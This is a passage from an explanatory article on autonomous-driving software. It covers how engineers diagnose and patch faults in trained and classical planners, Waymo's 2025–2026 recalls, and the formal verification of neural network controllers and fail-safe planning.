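This has the same structure as MPC, with a candidate plan, a predicted outcome and a score. But a classical planner predicts positions in metres, while SAFER predicts lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A separate trained component translates some of these numbers into sentences, such as a prediction that a red light will turn green in 0.9 seconds. In one published example, the translation placed a pedestrian near the path after 1.1 seconds, and in the recording the pedestrian appeared after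 0.9 seconds. These translations are useful, but they cover only the factors their designers chose, and they can be wrong even when the underlying prediction is right.

Like any trained model, a world model is also less reliable in rare situations. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that its predictions can look plausible and still miss unusual road users or the effects of the car's own actions. Errors about the car's own actions are especially bad for planning. A model trained mostly on uneventful drives may predict that the next lane will open up whenever the car moves over, because the human drivers in the recordings moved over when there was room.

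More computation doesn't necessarily correct this. In work with robots, Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026) found in *World-Coherent Decoding* that results depended more on selecting reliable futures than on generating more of them.

Test-time optimisation repeatedly adjusts a trajectory to improve the score that a trained network gives it, while the network's parameters stay fixed. If the network scores an unusual swerve too highly, the optimiser may find it, much as a policy trained on a fixed log drifts towards actions that its critic overrates. Classical optimisers also exploit mistakes in their cost functions, but an engineer can find the term responsible and change its weight.

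To reduce computation while driving, some researchers have moved the work back into training. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a network to predict the future, but on the road the system scores candidate trajectories from a stored summary of the current scene, without simulating what comes next. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) keeps the online computation and speeds it up by proposing several steps at once and having the full model verify them. This verification checks only that the proposed steps agree closely enough with the full model, so a dangerous trajectory would pass if the full model would have produced it too.

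An engineer who questions a decision by PDM-Closed can list its 15 candidates, see the predicted position of every other car, and recompute each score by hand. The engineer can also replay SAFER's calculation and get the same answer, but can't check most of the intermediate values against anything on the road.

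## What engineers can inspect, and how they fix a fault

Readable values matter most after a car has done something wrong. Suppose a driverless car is waiting at a red light. The light turns green and the junction is clear, but the car doesn't move for twelve seconds. Engineers have to find out why and prevent it from happening again, preferably without causing a new fault.

In *AI Transparency*, Bagnell (2024) uses a fault like this to argue for the design of Aurora's self-driving lorries. Their system consists of trained parts that produce readable predictions, such as the colour of the light. The same fault looks quite different in a single undivided network or a classical planner.

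### Diagnosing the green-light fault

In all three designs, the log can hold the camera images and other sensor data, the software version and the commands sent to the car. Engineers can replay this recording through the same software at their desks. To reproduce the fault exactly, they may need more than the sensor data. A planner that returns the best plan found by a deadline may search further on a faster computer, so the log has to record where it stopped. A planner that samples trajectories at random needs the same random numbers.

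Replay also can't show what happens after a corrected version of the software drives differently from the recorded car. If the new version drives off at a green light where the recorded car stayed still, the recording has no images from the middle of the junction, so engineers need a simulator to see what happens next.

| | Undivided network | Trained system with readable predictions | Classical planner |
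|---|---|---|---|
| **What else the log holds** | Internal numbers with no assigned meaning | Light colour, road users, their predicted motion, chosen trajectory | Scene state, predicted motion, each candidate's costs and broken constraints |
| **What engineers can replay** | The whole network, with original or edited images | Each stage alone, with corrected values put in | The planner alone, with a corrected scene state or new weights |
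| **What they can change** | Training data, loss or network design, then retrain | The faulty stage or its training data | A rule, weight or constraint |
| **What they must retest** | All driving | The changed stage, every stage that uses its output, then the whole car | Scenes where the change affects the choice, then the whole car |

With the undivided network, the log shows an acceleration of zero and no reason for it. Engineers can edit the recorded images to test possible causes, so Bagnell is a little too pessimistic in writing that they can only look for more training data, retrain and hope. If the network outputs a positive acceleration once they paint out a red shop sign beside the signal, they have a good idea which recordings to collect. They still don't know what went wrong inside the network, and an edited image may be so unlike the training data that this alone changes the output.

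With readable predictions, engineers can work through a list of possible faults. In Bagnell's list, the system may have missed the light, misread its colour, wrongly expected an approaching car to run its own red light, or predicted everything correctly and then made a bad decision. Suppose the car waited at a green light that the log records as red. Engineers replace "red" with "green" and rerun the later stages. If the car now goes, they have found the fault. If it still waits, there may be two faults, for example a misread light and a van that the system wrongly expects to enter the junction. The car would still wait if engineers corrected only one of these, so they have to try corrections in combination.

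Bagnell also argues that this design needs exponentially less data to verify, because engineers can test how the system reads traffic lights without trying every arrangement of other vehicles. If a junction has ten features with four variants each, checking the features separately takes 40 cases, while checking every combination takes 4¹⁰, or about a million. This is a company's argument for its own product, and Bagnell gives no measurements. The saving also depends on the features not interacting, but a lorry parked in front of a traffic light affects how well the system reads it.

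Bagnell accepts that the divisions have to come in the right places, and that engineers can trace a trained model's reasons only so far. The log may show that the system classified the light as red without showing why. The criticism doesn't apply to end-to-end systems that have readable stages.

### Why written code can be hard to diagnose

A classical planner's log can contain every step of the arithmetic, but engineers may still struggle to find the cause of a fault. Suppose a car waits four more seconds instead of crossing now because the planner gives waiting a lower total penalty. Waiting has a penalty of 8, all for lost time. Crossing has a penalty of 9, made up of 1.5 for acceleration, 3 for passing close to a parked van, 2.5 for a person standing on the corner and 2 for uncertainty about an oncoming car.

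No single number here is obviously wrong. The car would go if engineers lowered any of the four crossing penalties by slightly more than 1, or raised the penalty for lost time by slightly more than an eighth. Each change would also affect other scenes. If the engineers lower the penalty for passing close to people, the car will pass closer to people everywhere. A planner with 200 such weights has 19,900 pairs of weights that could interact, and engineers may have chosen many of the values to fix earlier problems that nobody now remembers.

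Splitting a system into many readable parts can have the same result. Waymo says the industry's early designs used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light turned green. It calls these designs "modular spaghetti" and says they became unmaintainable at scale. The company still rejects a single network from camera to steering wheel, because such a network's decisions are hard to understand.

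Developers of end-to-end systems make a different case against written rules. Vijay Badrinarayanan, vice president of AI at Wayve, told Reuters that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers didn't foresee. He argued that human drivers stay safe in such situations by becoming more cautious. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) includes the interview and also reports that Wayve's system does produce one readable output, a map of safe paths through traffic.

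Badrinarayanan may well be right about how a car drives in an unfamiliar scene, but the argument gives little help to an engineer who has to explain a twelve-second wait. Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system in a van in Japan, has this concern. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

### Explanations and what causes the action

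Developers have tried to make trained planners easier to diagnose. The simplest aid is an auxiliary output, an extra result that a network learns to produce alongside its trajectory, such as the colour of the traffic light. This helps engineers see what information the network has extracted from the images, but the trajectory may not depend on that information. For example, the network could correctly output "green" while the part that chooses the trajectory responds to a red shop sign.

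Engineers can test for this by changing the value and seeing whether the trajectory changes. If the planning stage receives the colour as an input, they can switch it from green to red and rerun that stage. If the colour is only a side output, switching it doesn't affect the trajectory, so they have to alter the internal numbers the network uses to compute it. The result is harder to interpret, because the same numbers may also carry information about the shop sign.

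When a Motional test car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist, the safety driver assumed that its experimental planner was responding correctly, but a separate backup system had applied the brakes. The car had detected the cyclist, but the planner wasn't using that information and had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes how CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), a tool from Motional and MIT, revealed this. CW-Net sits in the middle of a trained planner and converts the planner's internal numbers into scores for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The last stage of the planner has to use those scores to choose the trajectory. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled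 scenes. They also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions, and driving performance changed by less than 1%.

Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the concepts are part of the computation that turns sensor data into a trajectory. An explanation written afterwards by a separate program wouldn't be. In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. CW-Net showed a high score for a stopped vehicle, although there was no vehicle there. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, which ruled out the operator's explanation but not CW-Net's. Later analysis also confirmed that the backup system had braked for the cyclist.

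These cases are persuasive, but there are only two of them, and Motional chose an older experimental planner with known gaps. The broader studies instead measured how well people could predict what the car would do. The explanations helped safety drivers do this on a private track, and a larger online study with recorded scenes from Las Vegas had similar results. Better predictions are useful to a person who may have to take over, but a person can predict a car well from an explanation that only correlates with the cause of its behavior.

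The design does not guarantee that a concept score reflects only the concept it is named for. The difference between 0.31 and 0.34 for "close to cyclist" might carry information about something else, such as the width of the road. The last stage could learn to use that information, and the display would still attribute the decision to the cyclist. Researchers call this information leakage, and MIT News has described it as a problem for concept-based models in general. The display also doesn't show why the planner scored an empty road as a stopped vehicle, so engineers have to go back to the training data to find out.

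Some driving models instead generate text that describes their reasoning. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* presents the text from Alpamayo 1.5 as an aid to safety auditing. The text can describe situations for which nobody has defined a concept, but the trajectory may not depend on the text, just as it may not depend on an auxiliary output.

Suppose the model writes that it is waiting for a pedestrian, and the car waits. Even frequent agreement of this kind can't replace testing the connection between text and trajectory, which an auditor could do with two experiments. In the first, the auditor keeps the images and changes the sentence to "the crossing is empty". If the trajectory stays the same, the sentence wasn't controlling it. In the second, the auditor removes the pedestrian from the images and lets the model write a new sentence. If the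 car still waits and the model gives a different explanation, the pedestrian probably wasn't the reason. A model could pass both tests in one scene and fail them in the next, so the auditor would need results from many scenes, including ones in which the car drove badly.

### Patching and retraining

Once engineers have a likely cause, they can add a rule for the situation or retrain the model. For the green-light fault, the rule might be "if the light has been green for three seconds and the junction is clear, go". A rule has the advantage that engineers know when it applies, so they can search their recordings for every moment that meets the condition and check what the rule would have done.

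At some of those moments, a police officer may be holding back traffic by hand, or an ambulance may be approaching from the side. The patch then conflicts with the rules for police officers and ambulances, and engineers have to decide which rule takes priority. The patch also depends on other software to determine whether the junction is clear. If another team later changes that software, the patch will apply in different situations even though nobody has edited it.

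Retraining avoids the growing list of rules, but its effects are harder to confine. A toy model with two inputs is enough to show this. Let g be 1 for a green light, and let p measure how close a person is to the road. The car goes if

w₁g + w₂p > 0

where training has set w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.2. In the failed scene, somebody is standing on the corner with no intention of crossing, so g = 1 and p = 1. The sum is −0.2, and the car waits. A training step on this scene adds 0.2 to each weight, giving 1.2 and −1.0. The sum is now 0.2, and the car goes.

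In another scene, a person is stepping off the kerb, with g = 1 and p = 1.1. The old weights gave 1 − 1.32 = −0.32, so the car waited. The new ones give 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1, so the car drives towards the person. Weights of 1.05 and −1 would have handled both scenes correctly, but the engineers would have had to include the second scene in the training data to find them.

In a real network, the same parameters affect a vast number of scenes, and engineers can't foresee a change's side effects by reading the parameters. They can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every scene where the outputs differ. This finds side effects only in scenes that somebody has recorded or simulated, and it is hard to determine how much retesting a change requires.

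### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting the behaviour of other road users. The change set off an older feature elsewhere in the software that was meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on, although its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

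This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo itself wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. Waymo doesn't say whether the feature or the prediction method was trained or hand-written, so we can't tell from this case which kind of software is easier to maintain.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. They installed the repair across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. No collisions resulted, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations. NHTSA had meanwhile opened its own investigation after a media report and asked Waymo for other cases in which a car had passed a school bus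 with the stop arm out.

Waymo decided on the recall only on 2 December, when all 3,067 affected cars already had the new software. A software recall often records a repair that is already finished. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 over low-speed collisions with chains and gates, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software older than the release of 7 November 2024, six months before the recall.

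The flooding recall of May 2026 was different, because Waymo filed it before it had a permanent repair. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The system therefore didn't miss the water altogether, but it may have misjudged the depth, given stopping too little weight or done something else. The field for the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is blank. Also on 20 April, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. Engineers can make that kind of repair within hours, for any design, without knowing why the car failed.

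Freeway construction zones have been harder to deal with. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

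These two causes would need different repairs, and the new software addressed both. It improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority over other hazards and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began to restore freeway rides on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

The incidents recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. In another incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Another driver's video of the attempt spread on social media, although Waymo was already using a trained critic to check millions of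 miles of its driving each week for bad behaviour.

On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

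Two recalls followed, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had repaired before it filed. The other concerned the closed lanes, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The eleven incidents show that the June update didn't solve the problem on the road, but not whether the repair was incomplete, a later change undid part of it, or the cars had a different fault with the same result.

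## What can be proved about a trained network

When engineers retest an updated network on recordings and in simulation, they find faults only in the scenes they try, whereas a proof can also cover untested scenes. Such proofs are possible in principle because a trained network's weights stay fixed during the drive. This makes the network a fixed mathematical function, which engineers can study for as long as they like beforehand.

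The usual form of a property, which *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets out for networks that steer from images, is

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y

Engineers choose the sets X and Y. In the toy model of the green-light repair, the car went if w₁g + w₂p was above zero, where g was 1 for a green light and p measured how close a person was to the road. Let X contain every case with g = 1 and p between 1.1 and 1.5, which covers people stepping off the kerb. Let Y contain all sums of zero or less, which make the car wait. With the original weights, 1 and −1.2, the sum lies between −0.8 and −0.32, so the property holds. With the retrained weights, 1.2 and −1, it lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so the property fails. This check exposes the side effect of retraining even if nobody has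 recorded a person stepping off the kerb. Engineers have to repeat it after every update, because a proof about one set of weights doesn't apply to another.

### Bounds on a two-unit network

The toy model is a straight-line formula, so checking the ends of the range is enough. Most networks contain units that bend, usually ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative inputs with zero. Take a network with two of them,

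y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a range. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so the method concludes that y lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the property. The true maximum is 1, because whenever one unit outputs a positive number, the other outputs zero. The interval bound is too high because the calculation treats the two units as if each had its own x.

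A bound like this is loose, but the real output never falls outside the range it gives. If that whole range lies within Y, the property is proved. If part of it lies outside Y, the network may still satisfy the property, and engineers need a tighter bound or an actual input that breaks the property to find out.

Splitting the range at x = 0 gives a tighter bound. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs zero and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs zero and the first at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, so y never exceeds 1 within it.

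One split was enough here because both units bend at the same point. In a larger network, each unit whose input could be positive or negative may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Most never occur or are ruled out early, but the general problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. This means roughly that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

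### Solvers and bound propagation

A solver-based method looks for a violation, in this case an x between −1 and 1 for which y is above 1.5. It treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases. Either the input is positive and the output equals it, or the input is zero or less and the output is zero. Once the solver has chosen a case for every unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard methods solve exactly. Often the first few choices contradict each other, so the solver can discard every combination that includes them. The search ends when the solver finds a concrete input on which the network fails, or proves the property by ruling out every combination.

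Bound propagation works forwards from X and keeps more information than plain intervals do. For x between −1 and 1, a straight line lies above each unit:

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This proves the property without any split, because both lines are expressed in terms of the same x. CROWN, a widely used algorithm of this type, carries such lines through all the layers of a network. However, a straight line can't follow the bend in a unit's output. At x = 0 the first line is at 0.5 while the unit outputs zero, and gaps like this build up from layer to layer.

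The strongest current tools propagate linear bounds through the network, split a case wherever the bounds are too loose, and process many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

### From aircraft advisories to a yearly competition

Much of this work began with aircraft. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises them when and how sharply to turn. Its developers computed a very large table of scores for the possible advisories, like the braking table but with more variables. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to compress it. The networks also produce outputs for situations between the table's entries, and some of those outputs could be wrong even if a network reproduces every entry well.

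In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, and used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers and five outputs, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

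The same networks supply 186 of the problems in VNN-COMP, a yearly contest between verification tools, and each of these problems has a limit of 116 seconds. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that propagates bounds without splitting the problem into cases proved only 544 properties, but it also ran without a graphics processor. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

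Verification tools have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The competition's winner did so once, and another tool did so 955 times. Many tools also analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but a real computer rounds the result of almost every operation, so an output very close to the edge of Y can fall on either side. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that can be checked independently.

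### Following the car through time

A proof about a single output doesn't show where the car ends up, because the network's next input depends on what the car has just done. For that, engineers compute a reachable set, which contains all the states the system could enter within a given time under stated assumptions. (Some online planners use such sets too, to allow for what other road users might do.)

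The calculation starts with a set of possible positions and speeds for the vehicle. A tool bounds the commands that the network could give anywhere in that set, then bounds the motion that those commands could produce over one control period, perhaps a tenth of a second. This gives a new set of positions and speeds, and the tool repeats both steps from there. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole time that the calculation covers.

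Looseness is a bigger problem here than in a single pass through the network. The lane-keeping controller from the discussion of explicit MPC moves a car from a sideways offset x to x + u. It never moves the car more than half a metre in a step, and for offsets between −1 and 1 metre it uses u = −x/2. The real offset of a car that starts in that range therefore halves at every step and is at most a millimetre after ten steps.

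A tool that stores only ranges gives a very different answer. From x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, it computes a next offset between −1.5 and 1.5, because the ranges don't record that the car steers left only when it is too far right. Every step adds another half metre on each side, so after ten steps the computed range extends six metres either way, which is several lanes. A tool that keeps the formula u = −x/2 gets the exact next offset, x/2. For larger networks and realistic vehicle motion, the formulas are only approximate and some of the excess remains.

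In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep such formulas across time steps and also split the set of states partway through the drive. Their tool, CLIPPER, computed a result for 10 of 12 benchmark problems, compared with eight for the next-best tool. They still say existing solvers cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of autonomous systems.

### The cruise control benchmark

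The benchmark most similar to the braking example in this literature comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for closed-loop proofs. A network with five layers of 20 units controls the acceleration of a car that follows another. The network's five inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds.

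At the start, the following car travels at between 30 and 30.2 m/s and the leader at between 32 and 32.2 m/s, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres. The leader then receives a command to slow down at 2 m/s². The tools have to prove that for the next five seconds

gap ≥ 10 + 1.4v

where v is the following car's speed. At 30 m/s, the required gap is 52 metres.

All four tools in the 2026 comparison proved it:

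| Tool | Run time |
|---|---|
| immrax | 0.12 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.49 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.92 s |
| CORA | 3.18 s |

The fastest time isn't quite comparable to the others, because immrax models the network as updating its command continuously instead of every tenth of a second. This difference can change the result. In a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that the controller works, while immrax showed that a continuous version of the controller fails.

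The cruise control result covers every combination of starting values in the stated ranges, which no number of test drives could do. But the ranges are narrow. The proof doesn't cover a leader that brakes at 3 m/s² as in the braking example, a car that cuts in, or a radar that mismeasures the gap. It also covers only five seconds, after which the leader is still travelling at about 23 m/s, so it doesn't show that the following car could stop behind it.

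Proofs become much harder when a problem involves more control steps or a more complicated safety condition. In one benchmark, a controller must balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, issuing a new command every 0.02 seconds. Only one tool, CORA, completed a proof, and only after each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the starting states. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable, but the set of states CORA computed as reachable kept growing, and no tool has proved the full problem.

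How a network is trained can make it easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers of the same size that steer a simple robot around an obstacle. One learned from single states, as is usual, and the other from sets of nearby states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Engineers who want a proof therefore have a reason to plan for it before training, because getting one afterwards may be impractical.

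A closed-loop proof also needs assumptions about people. The suite includes a simplified aircraft system that tells a pilot when to climb or descend. The other aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the property requires the two to stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the allowed accelerations, CORA can prove the property for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second. With the same networks but a pilot who always makes the worst allowed choice, CORA can prove it only for 19.5.

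### The problem of specifying camera images

The cruise controller takes distances and speeds, so engineers can describe X with a few ranges. This doesn't work for a network that drives from camera pixels. The car should brake whenever the image shows a pedestrian in its path, but nobody can write down the set of all such images, because no list of brightness ranges separates pedestrians from statues, posters and shadows. Engineers could train a second network to decide which images belong in X, but any mistakes it made would carry over to the proof.

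Most proofs about image networks cover every image in which no pixel differs from one recorded image x₀ by more than a small amount ε. They show that the network gives the same answer for all of these images, a property researchers call robustness. With ε = 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person wouldn't notice.

Robustness is useful because tiny changes to an image can sometimes completely change a network's answer, but it doesn't guarantee safe driving. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. If a network misses a pedestrian in x₀, engineers may be able to prove that it also misses the pedestrian in every nearly identical image. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels can change by far more than ε, so a proof about x₀ doesn't cover the new image.

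A larger ε doesn't solve this. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a set wide enough to include a night-time version of a scene also includes images that no camera could produce. A network could fail on those images without being any less safe on the road.

Robustness is hard to prove even for small values of ε. Ladner and colleagues report on networks trained specifically to be provably robust when classifying small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the answer both correct and robust for only 66.0% when colour values could change by up to 2/255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, about 3% of the full range, classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and robust for 35.5%.

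### Replacing the camera with a model

Another approach is to add a second network that generates the camera image from a position and a few numbers describing the surroundings, then passes it to the driving network. Tools can then treat the two networks as one larger network with only a few inputs, and X becomes a set of positions again. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator draws a road with a car at a chosen distance, another network estimates that distance from the picture, and the tools check that the estimate stays close to the chosen value. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) applies a similar idea to lane following, in simulation and with a physical vehicle.

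The bounds can still be very loose, because a wide range of positions produces a wide range of images, which the controller turns into a wide range of possible actions (*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, 2025). More fundamentally, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a fallen motorcyclist if the generator never produces one.

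Ghalan and colleagues avoid a trained generator by blending pairs of images. They trained four small networks to steer a car at 20 mph in CARLA, with a separate controller holding the speed. Two networks, one for a highway and one for an arterial road, learned only in clear conditions. The other two also learned in fog, at night and in low sun. At many points on each route, the simulator rendered the same view in clear and in difficult conditions, and the set X contained every blend of the two:

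x(s) = clear image + s × (difficult image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1

This replaces thousands of unknown pixels with one unknown number, s. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound how far the steering could move from its value in clear conditions. They averaged this deviation over the route and compared it with a limit of about 0.84 degrees. A steering error of that size would move the car 0.67 metres sideways, the spare room it has on each side of the lane, in 1.85 seconds.

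The verdicts matched the simulated drives in 10 of the 12 cases with fog, night or low sun. In the other two, the method erred conservatively, failing to certify a car that stayed in its lane, because the bound allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to change from one point to the next. The six matches on the highway are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ghalan and colleagues chose the value of 1.85 seconds to fit the highway drives. They kept the same value for the arterial road.

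The bounds on individual images are proved, but the result for a whole route is only a prediction. A lap of the arterial road takes about four minutes at 20 mph, so a two-second steering error barely affects the average. A later error in the opposite direction can cancel it, but the car may already have left its lane. A car that drifts also receives images from positions that the calculation didn't include, which is how small errors compound in imitation learning.

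In full-strength fog on the arterial road, the network trained in clear conditions had an average steering deviation of only 69% of the limit, yet the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues point to fog at 41% strength, where the deviation rose to 101% of the limit, but that doesn't explain why the car failed in full-strength fog.

### How far the proofs are from current driving models

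The table compares these networks with two driving policies described earlier. The parameter count for the cruise controller follows from its layer sizes.

| Network | Size | Input | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller | 100 units, about 1,800 parameters | Five numbers | Closed-loop proof for five seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 300 units, about 13,000 parameters per network | Five numbers | Proofs about single advisories |
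| CARLA steering networks | 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs | Small camera image | Proved steering bounds for blended images |
| GIGAFLOW policy | 6 million parameters | Scene state | Closed-loop tests |
| KE:SAI policy | 68 million parameters | Camera images | Closed-loop tests |

None of the controllers in ARCH-COMP has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. VNN-COMP includes far larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, twice the size of KE:SAI's policy. But the properties to be proved for that classifier concern small changes to a single photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the size of X and the number of times the network's output feeds back into its input, as well as on the number of parameters.

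According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, most public papers on end-to-end driving report better test results or added safety features, and few offer formal guarantees.

GIGAFLOW's policy would be easier to specify than a camera network, because engineers could state its inputs in metres and metres per second. However, it has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as the cruise controller and must handle many road users instead of one. A proof would also have to assume that the perception software had detected all of them and located them correctly.

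## What can be proved about a planner that computes during the drive

A planner that searches or optimises on the road may go through thousands of steps to choose one trajectory, and the number can change with the scene. Engineers can't realistically list its answers in advance or bound them as they would a small network's output. They can prove something about every answer the procedure is able to return. Suppose the planner's program ends with this rule:

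if the plan passes the check, follow it; otherwise follow the fallback

If each plan is checked before the car follows it, and a fallback replaces any plan that fails, engineers can prove once, before the drive, that the car will follow only plans that passed the check or the fallback. The proof holds however the search arrives at a plan, even in scenes that nobody has tried. Engineers still have to show that passing the check means the car is safe, and that the car always has a fallback.

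### Always keeping a way out

The fallback is a proof by induction, which shows that a property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* applies this to a car whose planner can be any program.

Before the trip the car is stationary, and its fallback is to stay there. In each cycle the planner proposes a trajectory. The safety software keeps the first stretch and looks for an emergency manoeuvre from the end of that stretch to a safe state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. If it finds one, the car follows the new stretch and stores the new manoeuvre. If it doesn't, the car carries out the manoeuvre already stored. The car therefore has a complete plan that ends in a safe state throughout the drive.

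Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stalled lorry 62 metres ahead, and its emergency manoeuvre is to brake at 4 m/s², which takes 50 metres. The planner does not account for the lorry and keeps proposing 20 m/s. The car covers 5 metres in each quarter-second cycle. The software accepts the first 5-metre stretch because the car could still stop within 55 metres of its starting point, and the second because it could stop within 60. A third stretch would raise the total to 65, so the software rejects it, and the car brakes and stops two metres short of the lorry.

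The proof held even though the planner was wrong in every cycle. It depends on a stored manoeuvre staying valid until the car needs it. If the software checked the manoeuvre only against the most likely movements of other drivers, one unexpected movement could invalidate it. The check therefore has to cover everything that other road users might do under the stated assumptions.

### Recursive feasibility in MPC

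In model predictive control, the same idea is called recursive feasibility. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) defines this to mean that if the optimisation problem has a solution at one step, it also has one at the next. *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model* (2020) explains that constraints within the plan aren't enough to ensure this, because each problem starts where the last one left the car.

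The terminal condition, which requires the plan to end in a set E, guarantees recursive feasibility if the car can always remain in E. From every state in E, some control must keep the car in E without breaking a constraint. Engineers can then construct a solution to the next problem from the current plan. They drop the first step, which the car has already carried out, and add a step at the end that stays in E. The solver may find a better plan, but at least this one exists. (With uncertain motion, the construction also needs some margin for error.)

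For a car behind a slower lorry, E required a gap of at least 2 + (v² − w²)/16 metres, where v and w are the speeds of the car and the lorry. If both brake at 8 m/s², the gap and this minimum change at the same rate, w − v, so the car stays in E. If the lorry brakes less hard, the car has more than the minimum gap.

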